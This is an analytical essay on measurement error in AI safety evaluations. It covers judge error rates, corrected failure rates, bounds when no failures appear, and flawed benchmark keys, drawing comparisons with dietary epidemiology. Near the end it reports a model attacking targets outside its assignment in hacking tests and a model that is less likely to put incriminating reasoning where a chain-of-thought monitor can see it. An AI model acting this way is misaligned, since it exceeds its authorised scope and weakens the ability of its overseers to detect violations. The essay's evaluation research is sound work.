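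Uncertainty about the false-alarm rate accounts for 93% of the variance, so even an unlimited number of prompts would leave the upper end of the interval at 2.6%. Labelling more safe answers would narrow the interval, which would exclude zero with about 1,500 of them and run from 0.3% to 1.7% with 5,000. Labelling more harmful answers would hardly help. The best ratio is about 35 safe labels to each harmful one. The approximate rule from Lee and colleagues gives only 11 to 1, because it uses the observed rate in place of the true one.

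The evaluator could also have people label a random sample of 500 answers instead of using the judge. The sample would contain about five harmful answers, and the confidence interval would be 0.3% to 2.3%.

### Labelling flagged and unflagged answers separately

Those 500 random labels include only five harmful answers, so they give a very imprecise estimate of the judge's sensitivity. If the judge flags four of the five, the 95% interval runs from 28% to 99%. Every additional 1,000 random labels would add only about 10 harmful answers.

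A better plan uses the judge to find harmful answers. In the example, 29% of flagged answers are harmful, compared with 0.2% of the rest. If people label all 278 flagged answers, they find 80 harmful ones, and the judge's false alarms no longer affect the estimate because every flag has been checked. People then label a random sample of the unflagged answers to estimate how many failures the judge missed. If one answer in a sample of 500 is harmful, that implies about 19 harmful answers among the 9,722 unflagged ones, so the estimated overall rate is (80 + 19)/10,000, or 0.99%.

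| Answers labelled | Harmful answers found | Interval for true rate | Interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 5 | 0.3% to 2.3% | 28% to 99% |
| 278 flagged, 500 unflagged | 81 | 0.8% to 1.9% | 43% to 99% |
| 278 flagged, 2,000 unflagged | 84 | 0.9% to 1.3% | 62% to 94% |

The last two rows give the rate for these 10,000 answers, and the intervals for similar prompts in general would be slightly wider. The weighting is essential because an evaluator who pooled the 778 labels in the second row without it would wrongly conclude that the judge catches 80 of 81 harmful answers.

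Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged answers, so dividing these further and sampling more heavily where failures are likely would reduce it. Answers that a second judge flags could be one such group, since Messing found that judges' disagreements on AILuminate were concentrated in the borderline cases.

### When the judge flags nothing

The more important case for safety claims is an evaluation that finds no failures. The ordinary formula then gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0 to 0. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 warning that observing no events does not show that the risk is zero.

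If the judge flags a share r of answers in the long run, the chance that it flags none of n independent answers is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on r is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, approximately 3/n (the "rule of three"). If the judge flags none of 1,000 answers, the upper bound is therefore about 0.3%.

The bound on the true rate is higher if the judge misses failures. The flagged rate is at least sensitivity × true rate, so

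true rate ≤ 0.3% / sensitivity

If the judge misses half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.6%. False alarms can't weaken this bound, because they would only have added flags, but uncertainty about the judge's sensitivity does. If the evaluator estimated the 50% sensitivity by testing the judge on 20 known failures, of which it caught 10, the true sensitivity could be as low as 27%. A 95% bound that allows for both uncertainties is about 1.4%.

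Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how often an unsafe model would get a clean result on AdvBench, a safety benchmark with 520 prompts. If 0.1% of the model's answers are harmful, the chance is 59% with a perfect judge and would be 77% with a judge that misses half the failures. If 1% are harmful, the chances are 0.5% and 7%. A clean result on a benchmark of this size is therefore good evidence against common failures but weak evidence against rare ones.

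The rule of three assumes independent prompts, but many benchmarks contain families of prompts built from the same template. With 10 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1 within families, 520 prompts are equivalent to about 274 independent ones under Kaur's formula. That would raise the upper bound on the failure rate for a test with no failures from 0.57% to roughly 1.1%. Kaur also points out that the bound applies only to prompts like those in the test, so bounding the rate in real use requires a further assumption that links the two.

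Developers often report zero failures without giving an upper bound on the failure rate. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, the document that accompanies the model's release, Anthropic reports a 100% harmless rate on 300 prompts that violate its rules on elections. The upper bound on the harmful rate is 1.0%, or 2.0% if the grader misses half of all failures. The card also reports a refusal rate of 0.17% on 300 benign prompts, which matches 1 refusal in 600 answers and suggests two answers per prompt. Counting 600 answers would halve the bound, but two answers to the same prompt are not independent.

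Some failures are too rare for any of these designs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Such rare failures matter for widely used models because a service that gives 100 million answers a day would produce 1,000 failures a day at a rate of 1 in 100,000. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a method that makes failures more common before labeling, then estimates the original rate. With 1,024 labels for each target, its estimates tracked direct counts down to a few failures in 100,000. Direct sampling with the same number of labels found no failures for most targets.

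### Measured error rates of safety judges

Three comparisons with human labels show how much safety judges vary. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tests four judges on 596 answers, about 45% of them harmful. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) checks Claude Sonnet 3.5's marks on 855 pairs of answers, one given with stored memories from earlier tasks and one without. *SARSteer* (2025) checks a judge on 500 answers from models that accept audio. The rates below are calculated from their published figures.

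| Source | Judge or type of answer | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* | HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% |
| | Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 13% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 1% |
| | Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 1% |
| *Remembering More, Risking More* | Answers without memory | 95% | 5% |
| | Answers with memory | 99% | 17% |
| *SARSteer* | Audio models | 98% | 14% |

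Most of these judges are small or old by current standards, and the test sets contain far more harmful answers than ordinary use would produce. But with the HarmBench classifier's error rates, if 1% of answers were harmful, about 17% would be flagged. With Qwen2.5-3B's sensitivity, if none of 1,000 answers were flagged, the upper bound on the true harmful rate would still be about 5%.

Some common summary figures are misleading when failures are rare. *SARSteer* reports its judge's false negative rate as 3 in 500 (0.6%), but only 186 of the 500 answers were harmful, so the judge missed 1.6% of the harmful answers. In the worked example, dividing by all answers would give a miss rate of 0.2% for a judge that misses 20% of failures. Precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful, also depends on how common harmful answers are. The HarmBench classifier's precision was 84% on its test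 set but would be about 6% if 1% of answers were harmful.

The memory study also shows how differential error can exaggerate a safety difference. The share of answers that the human annotator labeled unsafe rose 11 points, from 9.7% without memory to 20.7% with it. The share that the judge labeled unsafe rose 20 points, from 13.3% to 33.6%. The judge's rise was larger mainly because it wrongly labeled more safe answers as unsafe when memory was used.

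Judges' error rates also differ between topics. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compares safety judges' verdicts with expert-audited labels on Chinese-language questions. One judge, PolyGuard, disagreed with the labels on 32% of answers about unethical content and 95% of those about violence and terrorism. When the benchmark used transformed versions of the questions, disagreement rose in 45 of 49 combinations of judge and category. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which covers human rights, three of four judges had more missed violations than false alarms. In one test, Fanar, one of the three, missed about 14 violations for every false alarm, and its safety filter often blocked it from judging the harmful cases.

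### Reworking a published estimate

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports how often the model gave harmless answers to harmful requests in seven languages. The rate was 94.67% (± 0.73%) through the programming interface (API) without extra instructions, and 99.53% (± 0.08%) in the consumer app, which adds safety instructions. The next table converts these figures to rates of harmful answers and corrects them under assumed error rates. It treats the published margins as 95% intervals and the error rates as exactly known.

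| Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | API | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | | 5.3% (4.6 to 6.1) | 0.47% (0.39 to 0.55) |
| 95% | 0.4% | 5.2% (4.4 to 6.0) | 0.07% (0 to 0.16) |
| 95% | 2% | 3.6% (2.8 to 4.4) | −1.6% (impossible) |
| 65% | 0% | 8.2% (7.1 to 9.3) | 0.72% (0.60 to 0.85) |
| 50% | 0% | 10.7% (9.2 to 12.1) | 0.94% (0.78 to 1.10) |

The corrected API rate ranges from 3.6% to 10.7%, a much wider range than the published margin. If the evaluator had estimated the third row's error rates from 500 safe and 100 harmful answers, the API interval would be 2.1% to 5.1%, twice as wide as the published one.

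A 2% false-alarm rate is impossible for the app, where the grader flagged only 0.47% of all answers, but possible for the API. Anthropic calls its grading "deliberately conservative" and says many of the flagged API answers discouraged drug use but included procedural detail. Whether these are false alarms depends on the definition of harm. The finding that the app is safer is more certain than either rate, because false alarms would have to be about 5 percentage points more common on the API to explain the whole gap.

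### Estimates below zero

Negative estimates are common when failures are rare. In the worked example with 500 safe labels, the corrected rate would be negative in about 11% of studies, and in about 45% if the true rate were 0.1%. Lee and colleagues cut their interval off at 0 and 1. This doesn't reduce its coverage, because the true rate can't be below 0 or above 1.

Replacing each negative estimate with zero biases the average upward when someone later pools the results. With a true rate of 0.1%, the average of many such estimates would be about 0.4%, so evaluators should keep the original values for pooling. If the whole interval lies below zero, as it does for the app with a 2% false-alarm rate, the error rates used in the correction are wrong, and cutting the interval off at zero would hide this by implying that the model never fails. Bayesian and maximum-likelihood methods avoid negative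 estimates by considering only rates from 0 to 1, but they can hide the same problem.

An evaluator who only needs to show that the true rate is below some limit can avoid the division by J. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts the limit into the share of answers the judge would be expected to flag if the true rate were at that limit. In the worked example, a limit of 1% becomes 2.78%. After allowing for uncertainty in the false-alarm rate, which is estimated from 500 safe labels, the judge would have to flag fewer than about 1.7% of answers for the model to pass at the 5% significance level. A model with no failures would have about 2% of its answers flagged, so it would pass only about a third of the time. With 5,000 safe labels, it would pass more than 90% of the time.

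## When the reference labels are wrong too

Regression calibration depends on accurate reference measurements in the validation study, and PPI++ on accurate human labels. Errors in these references bias the corrected estimate, and its confidence interval does not account for that bias. Epidemiologists call an imperfect reference an alloyed gold standard. Nutrition researchers used such references to correct their results for years before they could measure the resulting bias.

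### Errors that two self-reports share

Regression calibration still works with a noisy reference if the reference's errors are unrelated to both true intake and the questionnaire's errors. But the usual reference, a 24-hour recall or a diet record, depends on the same person's honesty and judgement as the questionnaire.

Kipnis, Carroll and colleagues (1999), in *Implications of a new dietary measurement error model*, gave each person a constant bias of their own. In the version that Kipnis, Subar and colleagues (2003), in *Structure of dietary measurement error*, tested against biomarkers, the questionnaire report w and the recall f are

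w = a + bx + r + u

f = c + dx + s + v

where x is true intake and u and v are noise that changes from one report to the next. Values of b and d below 1 represent the flattened slope. The terms r and s are person-specific biases, the amounts by which one person consistently over- or under-reports on each instrument.

When researchers regress the recall on the questionnaire to estimate λ, they get

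apparent λ = dλ + cov(r, s)/var(w)

In the study of salt and blood pressure, the true slope is 1, the naive slope is 0.50, λ is 0.5 and the reports have a variance of 2. Suppose that d is 1 and the two biases have a covariance of 0.3. The apparent λ is then 0.50 + 0.15 = 0.65, and the corrected slope is 0.50/0.65 = 0.77, so the correction removes only about half the bias. If the recalls also have a variance of 2, then with 10,000 people in the main study and 1,600 in the validation study, the interval would be about 0.72 to 0.82, well below the true slope of 1.

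A flattened slope in the recall has the opposite effect. With d = 0.7, it would exactly cancel the shared bias. With d = 0.6 and no shared bias, the apparent λ would be 0.30 and the corrected slope would be 1.67, a large overcorrection.

### The OPEN study

The Observing Protein and Energy Nutrition (OPEN) study compared self-reports with measurements that don't depend on what people say. Its 484 participants, aged 40 to 69 and living in Montgomery County, Maryland, completed a food frequency questionnaire and 24-hour recalls. The researchers measured their protein intake from nitrogen in urine and their energy intake with doubly labelled water, a drink containing marked hydrogen and oxygen. They used the rate at which the body lost the marked hydrogen and oxygen to calculate how much energy each person burned, which equals intake when body weight is stable.

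The National Cancer Institute's summary of the results, *Structure of Dietary Measurement Error*, reports that the questionnaire's attenuation factors for energy and total protein were close to zero. Kipnis and colleagues calculated that a true relative risk of 2 would appear as 1.1 or less, which implies a λ of at most 0.14. For protein adjusted for energy intake, it would appear as about 1.3, which implies a λ of about 0.38. The recall failed both conditions for a reference because its errors depended on true intake and its person-specific bias was correlated with the questionnaire's.

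*Empirical evidence of correlated biases in dietary assessment*, an earlier analysis of 160 women in Cambridge, England, reports that the questionnaire could attenuate a nutrient's effect 51% more than the standard approach suggested. A study would then need to be 2.3 times as large, because the required sample grows with 1/λ² and 1.51² is about 2.3.

Kipnis and colleagues had already warned that shared bias cast doubt on negative findings, such as the failure to link fat intake to breast cancer. Rosner and his colleagues had concluded that measurement error could not explain that failure for saturated fat, but they used diet records as the reference. No biomarker can check whether the factor of 1.51 also applies to saturated fat. If it does, the upper limit of Rosner's corrected interval would rise from a 20% increase in risk per 10 g to about 32%.

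An imperfect reference can still be better than none. *Evaluation of the 24-Hour Recall as a Reference Instrument* (2017) pooled five biomarker studies and found that recalls overstated λ substantially for energy and sodium, less for protein and potassium, and hardly at all for nutrient densities (nutrient intake relative to energy intake). In disease models containing energy and at least one nutrient, calibrating with recalls reduced the predicted bias for nutrients on average, but did not reduce the bias in the energy coefficient.

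### Labellers and judges with the same blind spots

Human labellers can make the same mistakes as a judge, such as accepting wrong answers that are fluent and confident. Take the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and a model A with a true score of 50%. Suppose the labellers pass every correct answer and a fifth of the incorrect ones. The judge may pass those same incorrect answers, or its mistakes may be unrelated to the labellers' mistakes.

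| | Same mistakes | Unrelated mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's agreement with labels (true accuracy 85%) | 95% | 79% |
| Judge's apparent J (true value 0.70) | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Corrected score of A (true score 50%) | 60% | 60% |
| Corrected gain of B over A (true gain 10 points) | 7.6 | 12.0 |

The corrected score is 60% in both columns because the labellers pass 60% of A's answers. Any correction calibrated on A's own answers will give 60%, whether or not the judge shares the labellers' mistakes. The last row divides the judge's observed 7-point gain by the apparent J, as in a shared calibration. Shared mistakes make J look too close to 1, so this correction is too small, as in the dietary result. An evaluator who picks judges by their agreement with people may therefore favour those that repeat people's mistakes.

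### Wrong answer keys

An answer key is a reference too, and recent audits have found far more errors in keys and questions than benchmark builders expected. One example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems maintained by the research group Epoch AI. The original release estimated that 7% of its problems were faulty. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) estimated that existing models would solve at most 70% of the problems with unlimited attempts. It took 10% as a conservative figure for faulty problems and concluded that the remaining 20% were probably out of the models' reach.

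Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the corrected version, in which 135 problems were repaired and 12 removed, together 42% of the total. Subtracting a third instead of 10% in the earlier sum would leave no sound problems out of reach.

Older benchmarks have lower but still important error rates. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred model, cites an estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors, and notes that wrong answer keys limit the achievable score on ArabicMMLU to about 96%. On such a test, the gap between models scoring 94% and 96% may be due more to errors in the key than to differences between the models.

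In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent flagged major faults in 25.7% of the tasks, ranging from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment. On three benchmarks with lists of confirmed faults, it found 63% to 83% of the listed faults, but only 41% to 58% of its findings matched a listed fault. Multiplying the overall 25.7% by each benchmark's match rate and dividing by its detection rate gives roughly 13% to 22%. However, the lists are incomplete, so some of the unmatched findings are probably real faults.

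Many audits check only the answers that a benchmark marks wrong, which can only raise scores. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by physicists of questions from six benchmarks. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the review. But the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, and 116 of the original 202 questions were kept. Deleting 86 questions with a score of zero would alone raise 47.3% to 82%. If those questions were defective, removing them was right, but defective questions that the model happened to pass stayed in.

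This selection also creates differential error. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both started at 47.0%, but Fable 5 finished 3 points behind. The auditors would never have reviewed a faulty question that only Fable 5 failed, so the gap is weak evidence of a real difference. The result for CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter physics, is more convincing. The auditors kept 49 of its 50 questions and repaired 29 of those, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% under the same grading procedure.

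Correcting the answer key does not help if the question itself is flawed. *HLE-Verified* (2026) separates errors in Humanity's Last Exam questions, such as missing conditions, from errors in the answers and worked solutions. Wang and colleagues attribute 69% of the major faults in science benchmarks to the instructions. Someone has to decide what an ambiguous question means before a model's response to it can be rescored.

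### More than one defensible label

Some questions have no single right label. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) reports that on ST-VQA, which asks short questions about images, an AI judge accepted 28% to 48% of the answers that the official scorer had counted as errors. Counting those answers as correct would add 7.5 to 10.8 points to the models' scores. The judge was given only text and reviewed only the rejected answers, so the added points are an estimate with its own errors.

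Judgments of safety or quality leave more room for disagreement. Even the maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of patches that the projects had already merged. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, distinguish three reasons why raters differ. Raters may interpret the item differently, find two labels reasonable and have to pick one, or make a careless mistake, and only the careless mistake is an error in the ordinary sense.

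Suppose that 30 of 100 answers are clearly harmful, 50 are clearly safe, and 20 could reasonably be labeled either way. When forced to choose, people call a quarter of the borderline answers harmful and a judge calls three quarters of them harmful. The rate of harmful answers is then 35% by the human labels and 45% by the judge's, although neither set of labels contains a mistake. PPI++ would lower the judge's figure to 35% and put a narrow interval around it, but any rate from 30% to 50% is defensible.

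Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters to select every label they consider reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option. In the example, the evaluator could then report that 30% of answers are clearly harmful and 20% are borderline. Whether a borderline answer counts as harmful is a policy decision, and forcing raters to choose one label leaves that decision to each rater's habits. In a test where five commercial models rated the toxicity of comments, the model with the best conventional agreement scores performed 34% worse than the one their method selected.

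### Remedies and their limits

The best remedy is a second reference whose errors have a different source, as biomarkers do. For some AI tasks, this can be a proof checker or a physical experiment, and experts can also label answers without seeing the judge's verdict. Repeating the original procedure cannot provide such a reference. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) reports an audit of nine benchmarks that test whether models can apply written rules. In one benchmark, a program had omitted an instruction to enter zero in place of a negative amount, and restoring it changed 27 of 300 reference answers on tax. In another, rerunning the code that had produced the reference answers reproduced the inconsistent ones.

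Even without an outside reference, conflicting labels on identical questions can show that some labels are wrong. Xiao and Cai found 60 groups of identical inputs with different labels in the test portion of PolicyGuardBench. Any set of answers that treats identical inputs the same way must disagree with at least 61 of the 11,545 labels. This figure is a minimum because it leaves out errors that the labellers made every time.

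Another approach is to model several imperfect measurements together. If a questionnaire w, a recall f and a blood marker m have independent errors, the share of the variance in w that true intake explains is

cov(w, f) × cov(w, m) / [cov(f, m) × var(w)]

The measurements don't have to be perfect, but the formula assumes that their errors are uncorrelated. If w and f share a bias, cov(w, f) is too large, and in the salt example the formula gives 0.65 again instead of 0.5. The assumption would also fail for most panels of AI judges, whose errors Kohli and Hossain and their colleagues found to be substantially correlated.

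When nobody can measure the reference's errors, a sensitivity analysis shows how much they could matter. In *Using surrogate biomarkers to improve measurement error models in nutritional epidemiology*, Keogh, White and Rodwell (2013) varied the usual assumptions about measurement error in fruit and vegetable intake, using data from a British study of more than 25,000 people. They used vitamin C in the blood as an imperfect marker of intake. Depending on the assumptions, error could greatly weaken a diet-disease association or slightly strengthen it, and common assumptions could lead to a large overcorrection.

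The same exercise is easy for a benchmark score. The next table starts from the running example's PPI++ estimate of 50% (45% to 55%) and applies the Rogan-Gladen formula again, this time to correct for the labellers' errors.

| Labellers' sensitivity | Labellers' specificity | Implied true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% (45 to 55) |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 50% (44 to 56) |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 56% (50 to 61) |
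| 1.00 | 0.90 | 44% (39 to 50) |
| 1.00 | 0.80 | 38% (31 to 44) |

If labellers pass one incorrect answer in ten, the score shifts by 6 points, which is more than the interval's margin of 5. The analysis is useful only if it considers a wide enough range of error rates, and a range that stopped at 10% would have been far too narrow for FrontierMath.

An evaluator who cannot check whether the reviewers are right can still accurately report that these reviewers, following these instructions, would mark 50% of the answers correct, with a 95% interval of 45% to 55%. The interval has its stated coverage for that share. Treating it as an interval for the share that is truly correct assumes that the reviewers are right, and more labels from the same reviewers cannot test that assumption.

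## Should developers be required to correct their intervals?

Confidence intervals were rare in AI results when Miller wrote in 2024, but some developers now publish them. Many evaluators still report a judge's raw marks without a correction or an interval, which Fiedler describes as common practice. A regulator could require developers to do better. Correction is voluntary in nutritional epidemiology, so that field's record gives some idea of what happens without a requirement.

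### What developers report now

Reporting of intervals varies even within one document. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 95% intervals for results on a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). On HealthBench Professional, which tests answers for clinicians, it reports a score of 64.7 for Astra and 60.5 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no interval for the 4.2-point gain.

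OpenAI already adjusts HealthBench scores for length, because longer answers have more chances to meet the grader's criteria. It subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. The adjustment raised GPT-5.6 Sol's gain over GPT-5.5 from 6.9 to 8.7 points, because the newer model's answers were shorter. A developer that can adjust scores for length could also adjust them for the grader's error rates. No interval, however, covers mistakes in configuring the test. OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench scores for such a mistake nineteen days after publishing the card.

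In its 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI warned that its 95% intervals could be "overly tight". It had calculated them by resampling the model's attempts at each problem, which accounts for random variation between attempts but not for the choice of problems. If a model always solves 10 of 20 problems and never solves the other 10, resampling its attempts gives an interval from 50% to 50%, while treating the problems as a random sample gives one from 28% to 72%.

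OpenAI's warning does not cover grader error. For the same card's questions about biological threats, OpenAI used an older model as the judge and checked how well the judge agreed with a biosecurity expert. OpenAI then adjusted the grading criteria but did not publish the judge's sensitivity or specificity alongside the results.

Some published figures are more precise than the evidence could justify. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card estimates that 99.9534% of the model's outputs will not violate the company's harassment policy. Even with a perfect grader, establishing the last digit would take a simple random sample of about 7 billion outputs. A grader that wrongly flagged one safe output in 2,000 would produce a violation rate of 0.05% even if no output violated the policy, which is slightly more than the 0.0466% in OpenAI's estimate.

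For other results, readers can't calculate even the ordinary error bar. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy point out that OpenAI did not say how many test items were in an internal benchmark of factual errors. They also describe how companies re-run evaluations under different conditions to get higher scores. An interval calculated from the final run does not show how many runs came before it.

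The UK AI Security Institute's results in the Astra card are easier to use because they include counts. In simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 tests when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. A reader can calculate from the counts alone that the 95% interval for 2 in 500 is about 0.05% to 1.4%.

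Error bars are also hard to interpret when readers don't know what they include. Anthropic describes the net accuracy of its Claude Mythos 5.1 model on factual questions as slightly below that of Mythos 5, but "within error bars". If those bars cover only the choice of questions, they don't account for the possibility that the grader was more lenient to Mythos 5.1, which would make the measured drop smaller than the real one.

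Benchmark builders leave similar gaps in their reporting. In a survey of ten benchmarks, Messing found that AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena report intervals that account for the choice of items, but none of the ten separates the variation due to prompts or temperature. A rule that only adopted NIST's statistical model would not fill the gap, because the model has no term for the grader.

### What epidemiologists ask of one another

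STROBE-nut, the reporting guideline for nutritional epidemiology, doesn't require researchers to correct for measurement error. Its 24 recommendations, explained in *An Extension of the STROBE Statement for Observational Studies in Nutritional Epidemiology* (Hörnell, Berg and colleagues, 2017), supplement STROBE, a checklist for observational studies that more than 100 journals endorse. Item 12.3 is "Report any adjustments for measurement error", so researchers who make no adjustment still comply. Hörnell and colleagues stress that reporting guidelines don't prescribe how to conduct a study.

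STROBE-nut is more demanding about disclosure. Under item 8.6, researchers should report how valid their dietary measurements are. Hörnell and colleagues list the useful details: the reference method, the population, the sample size, and whether validity differs between subgroups. For an AI benchmark, the equivalent would be reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, along with the number of human labels used to estimate them.

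Few epidemiologists correct for measurement error. Shaw, Deffner and colleagues (2018), in *Epidemiologic analyses with error-prone exposures*, examined 51 papers from 2014 and 2015 that related diet to cancer, cardiovascular disease or diabetes. Researchers acknowledged error in their dietary data in 48 of the papers but adjusted for it in only five, using regression calibration in two and averaging repeated measurements in three. Some researchers wrongly assumed that error could only weaken an association, or that a prospective study was immune to bias.

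Shaw and colleagues then searched for dietary studies with a correction and found 27. In 24 of these, the researchers widened the interval to allow for uncertainty in the correction. But of the 26 that applied regression calibration, 14 used another self-report as the reference and only four used a biomarker. Most of these corrections therefore risked the shared bias that the OPEN study measured.

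The pattern is similar across medicine. Brakenhoff, Mitroiu and colleagues (2018), in *Measurement error is often neglected in medical literature*, reviewed 565 research papers published in 12 leading journals in 2016. Of these, 247 mentioned measurement error, but only 18 included any attempt to investigate or correct it.

A more recent survey, *Survey of practices of handling exposure measurement errors in modern epidemiology* (Russell, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), found some improvement. It sampled 64 papers from 2022 in three leading epidemiology journals. In 24 papers the researchers mentioned error but treated it as negligible without checking, and in eight they ignored it. In 14 they ran sensitivity analyses, and in eight they tried to estimate how much the error had changed their result.

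These surveys can't show whether STROBE-nut helped, because the papers that Shaw and colleagues examined predate the guideline and the 2025 survey covers all kinds of exposure, not only diet. They do show that researchers can know about a problem for decades, have the software to address it, and still not do so. Shaw and colleagues suggest that authors may make the effort only when poor treatment of error threatens publication.

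### The case for a requirement

AI developers face less outside pressure than epidemiologists do. A journal can reject a paper, but a developer publishes its own system card and has a commercial interest in the results. Readers can't make the correction because it depends on error rates that only someone with labelled answers can estimate. The uncorrected interval also becomes more misleading as tests get larger.

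The developer usually chooses the judge and the prompt as well. Messing cites work by Baumann and colleagues, who varied the model and the prompt in studies that use language models to label data. With leading models, 31% of the hypotheses they tested led to incorrect conclusions. An analyst who chose the configuration deliberately could reverse the sign of 68% of the statistically significant effects. These were labelling tasks, not benchmarks, but a developer who picks a judge has the same freedom.

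PPI++ removes much of the advantage of choosing a lenient judge, because its expected score is the same with any judge. A developer could still try several judges and report the highest estimate, but the differences between the estimates would mostly be sampling noise, which shrinks as labels are added.

Developers can usually afford the labels. AICET's labelling of feedback on computer programs took about 200 hours. If each label takes five minutes, 600 labels for each of two models would take 100 hours, which would cost little compared with training a leading model.

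### The case against, and how far it holds

One objection to a requirement is that a correction sometimes makes a claim worse. In Fiedler's biology comparison, requiring the shared correction would have more than doubled a false gap between the models. A requirement should therefore call for labels on both models' answers, although this doubles the labelling cost. Publishing the raw result beside the corrected one would at least show readers how much the correction changes it.

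A requirement could also give developers new choices to exploit. In that biology comparison, different corrections put different models ahead, so a developer free to choose could have defended either conclusion. Committing to a method before seeing the results would prevent this. Writing one formula into law would be riskier, because the methods are still changing. Messing quotes a 2025 paper by Dobriban, who argues that a unified statistical methodology for evaluations "remains to be developed". A regulator can more safely specify which labels developers must collect and publish.

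Some graders may need no correction. If a program checks every answer perfectly, J is 1 and the Rogan-Gladen formula returns the raw score. But it is hard to know which graders qualify. FrontierMath seemed to have exact answers until reviewers found fatal errors in about a third of its problems. An exemption should therefore depend on an audit. If reviewers check 300 randomly chosen marks and find no mistakes, the 95% upper bound on the share of wrong marks is 1%, so grader error can shift the score by at most about 1 point.

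Cost is a stronger objection when failures are rare. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra and with GPT-5.6 Sol, and an AI monitor flagged seriously misaligned behaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. OpenAI reports this as 53% fewer flags for Astra. Treating the two counts as independent gives a 95% interval of 30% to 69% fewer.

That interval assumes the monitor catches the same share of each model's violations. The monitor judged each model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before acting, and OpenAI reports in the same card that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information there. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's violations but only 60% of Astra's, the true reduction would be about 38%. If it caught Astra's less than half as often as Sol's, there would be no reduction.

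Reviewers could easily check the 107 flags, but they would have trouble finding the violations that the monitor missed. Suppose they read 2,000 random unflagged runs from each model and found no violations. By the rule of three, there could still be up to about 80 missed violations per model, more than the monitor flagged for either. Lowering that bound to 10 would take about 16,000 reviews per model, and a long coding session takes much more than five minutes to read.

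An easier approach is to plant known violations and measure what share the monitor catches for each model. OpenAI already validates its monitor on synthetic cases, so it could publish these rates. Planted violations may be easier to spot than real ones, which would make the monitor look more sensitive than it is. But a large difference between the two models' rates would still be a clear reason to doubt the claimed reduction.

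Expert labels are expensive too, although developers already pay for some. For the o3 card, OpenAI had 19 scientists with doctorates set a human baseline on 108 questions about laboratory protocols. Publishing labelled answers on dangerous topics is a harder problem, because an answer about making a pathogen can be as hazardous with a label as without one.

### Four designs applied to one claim

A rule could require developers to disclose the grader's error rates, release a sample of labelled answers, or report a corrected interval beside the raw one. Alternatively, an outside evaluator could make the correction.

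The claim that model B beats model A by 7 points (3 to 11) is a useful test because both models have a true score of 60% and the judge is more lenient toward B. The table shows typical results with 1,000 judged answers per model, plus another 200 random answers with human labels for each model the labels cover.

| Requirement | B's lead in points |
|---|---|
| Raw interval only | 7 (3 to 11) |
| Error rates disclosed, measured on A only | 11.7 (4.6 to 18.7) |
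| Error rates disclosed for each model | 0 (−14 to 14) |
| Labelled samples released for each model | 0 (−8 to 8) |
| Corrected interval, developer chooses the method | Any of the three results above |
| Outside evaluator labels both models' answers | 0 (−8 to 8) |

Disclosing error rates is the least demanding option, but it makes the comparison worse if the developer measures them only on model A, because correcting both models' scores with A's rates enlarges the false lead. Using separate rates for each model removes the false lead, but the interval is wide because the reader doesn't know how the human labellers scored each model.

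Developers could solve this by publishing four counts for each model from a random labelled sample: correct answers the judge passed, correct answers it failed, incorrect answers it passed, and incorrect answers it failed. When answers are marked only right or wrong, PPI++ requires just these counts and the judge's overall pass rate. Readers could then calculate the narrower interval of −8 to 8 without seeing any answers. Requiring developers to publish the counts would also leave the choice of formula open.

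Releasing the labelled answers, and not only the counts, lets outsiders check whether the labels are right. But once a developer releases test questions, later models may train on them. OpenAI has kept one of its sets of biology questions unpublished, and it cites this as a reason to believe that its models have not seen the answers.

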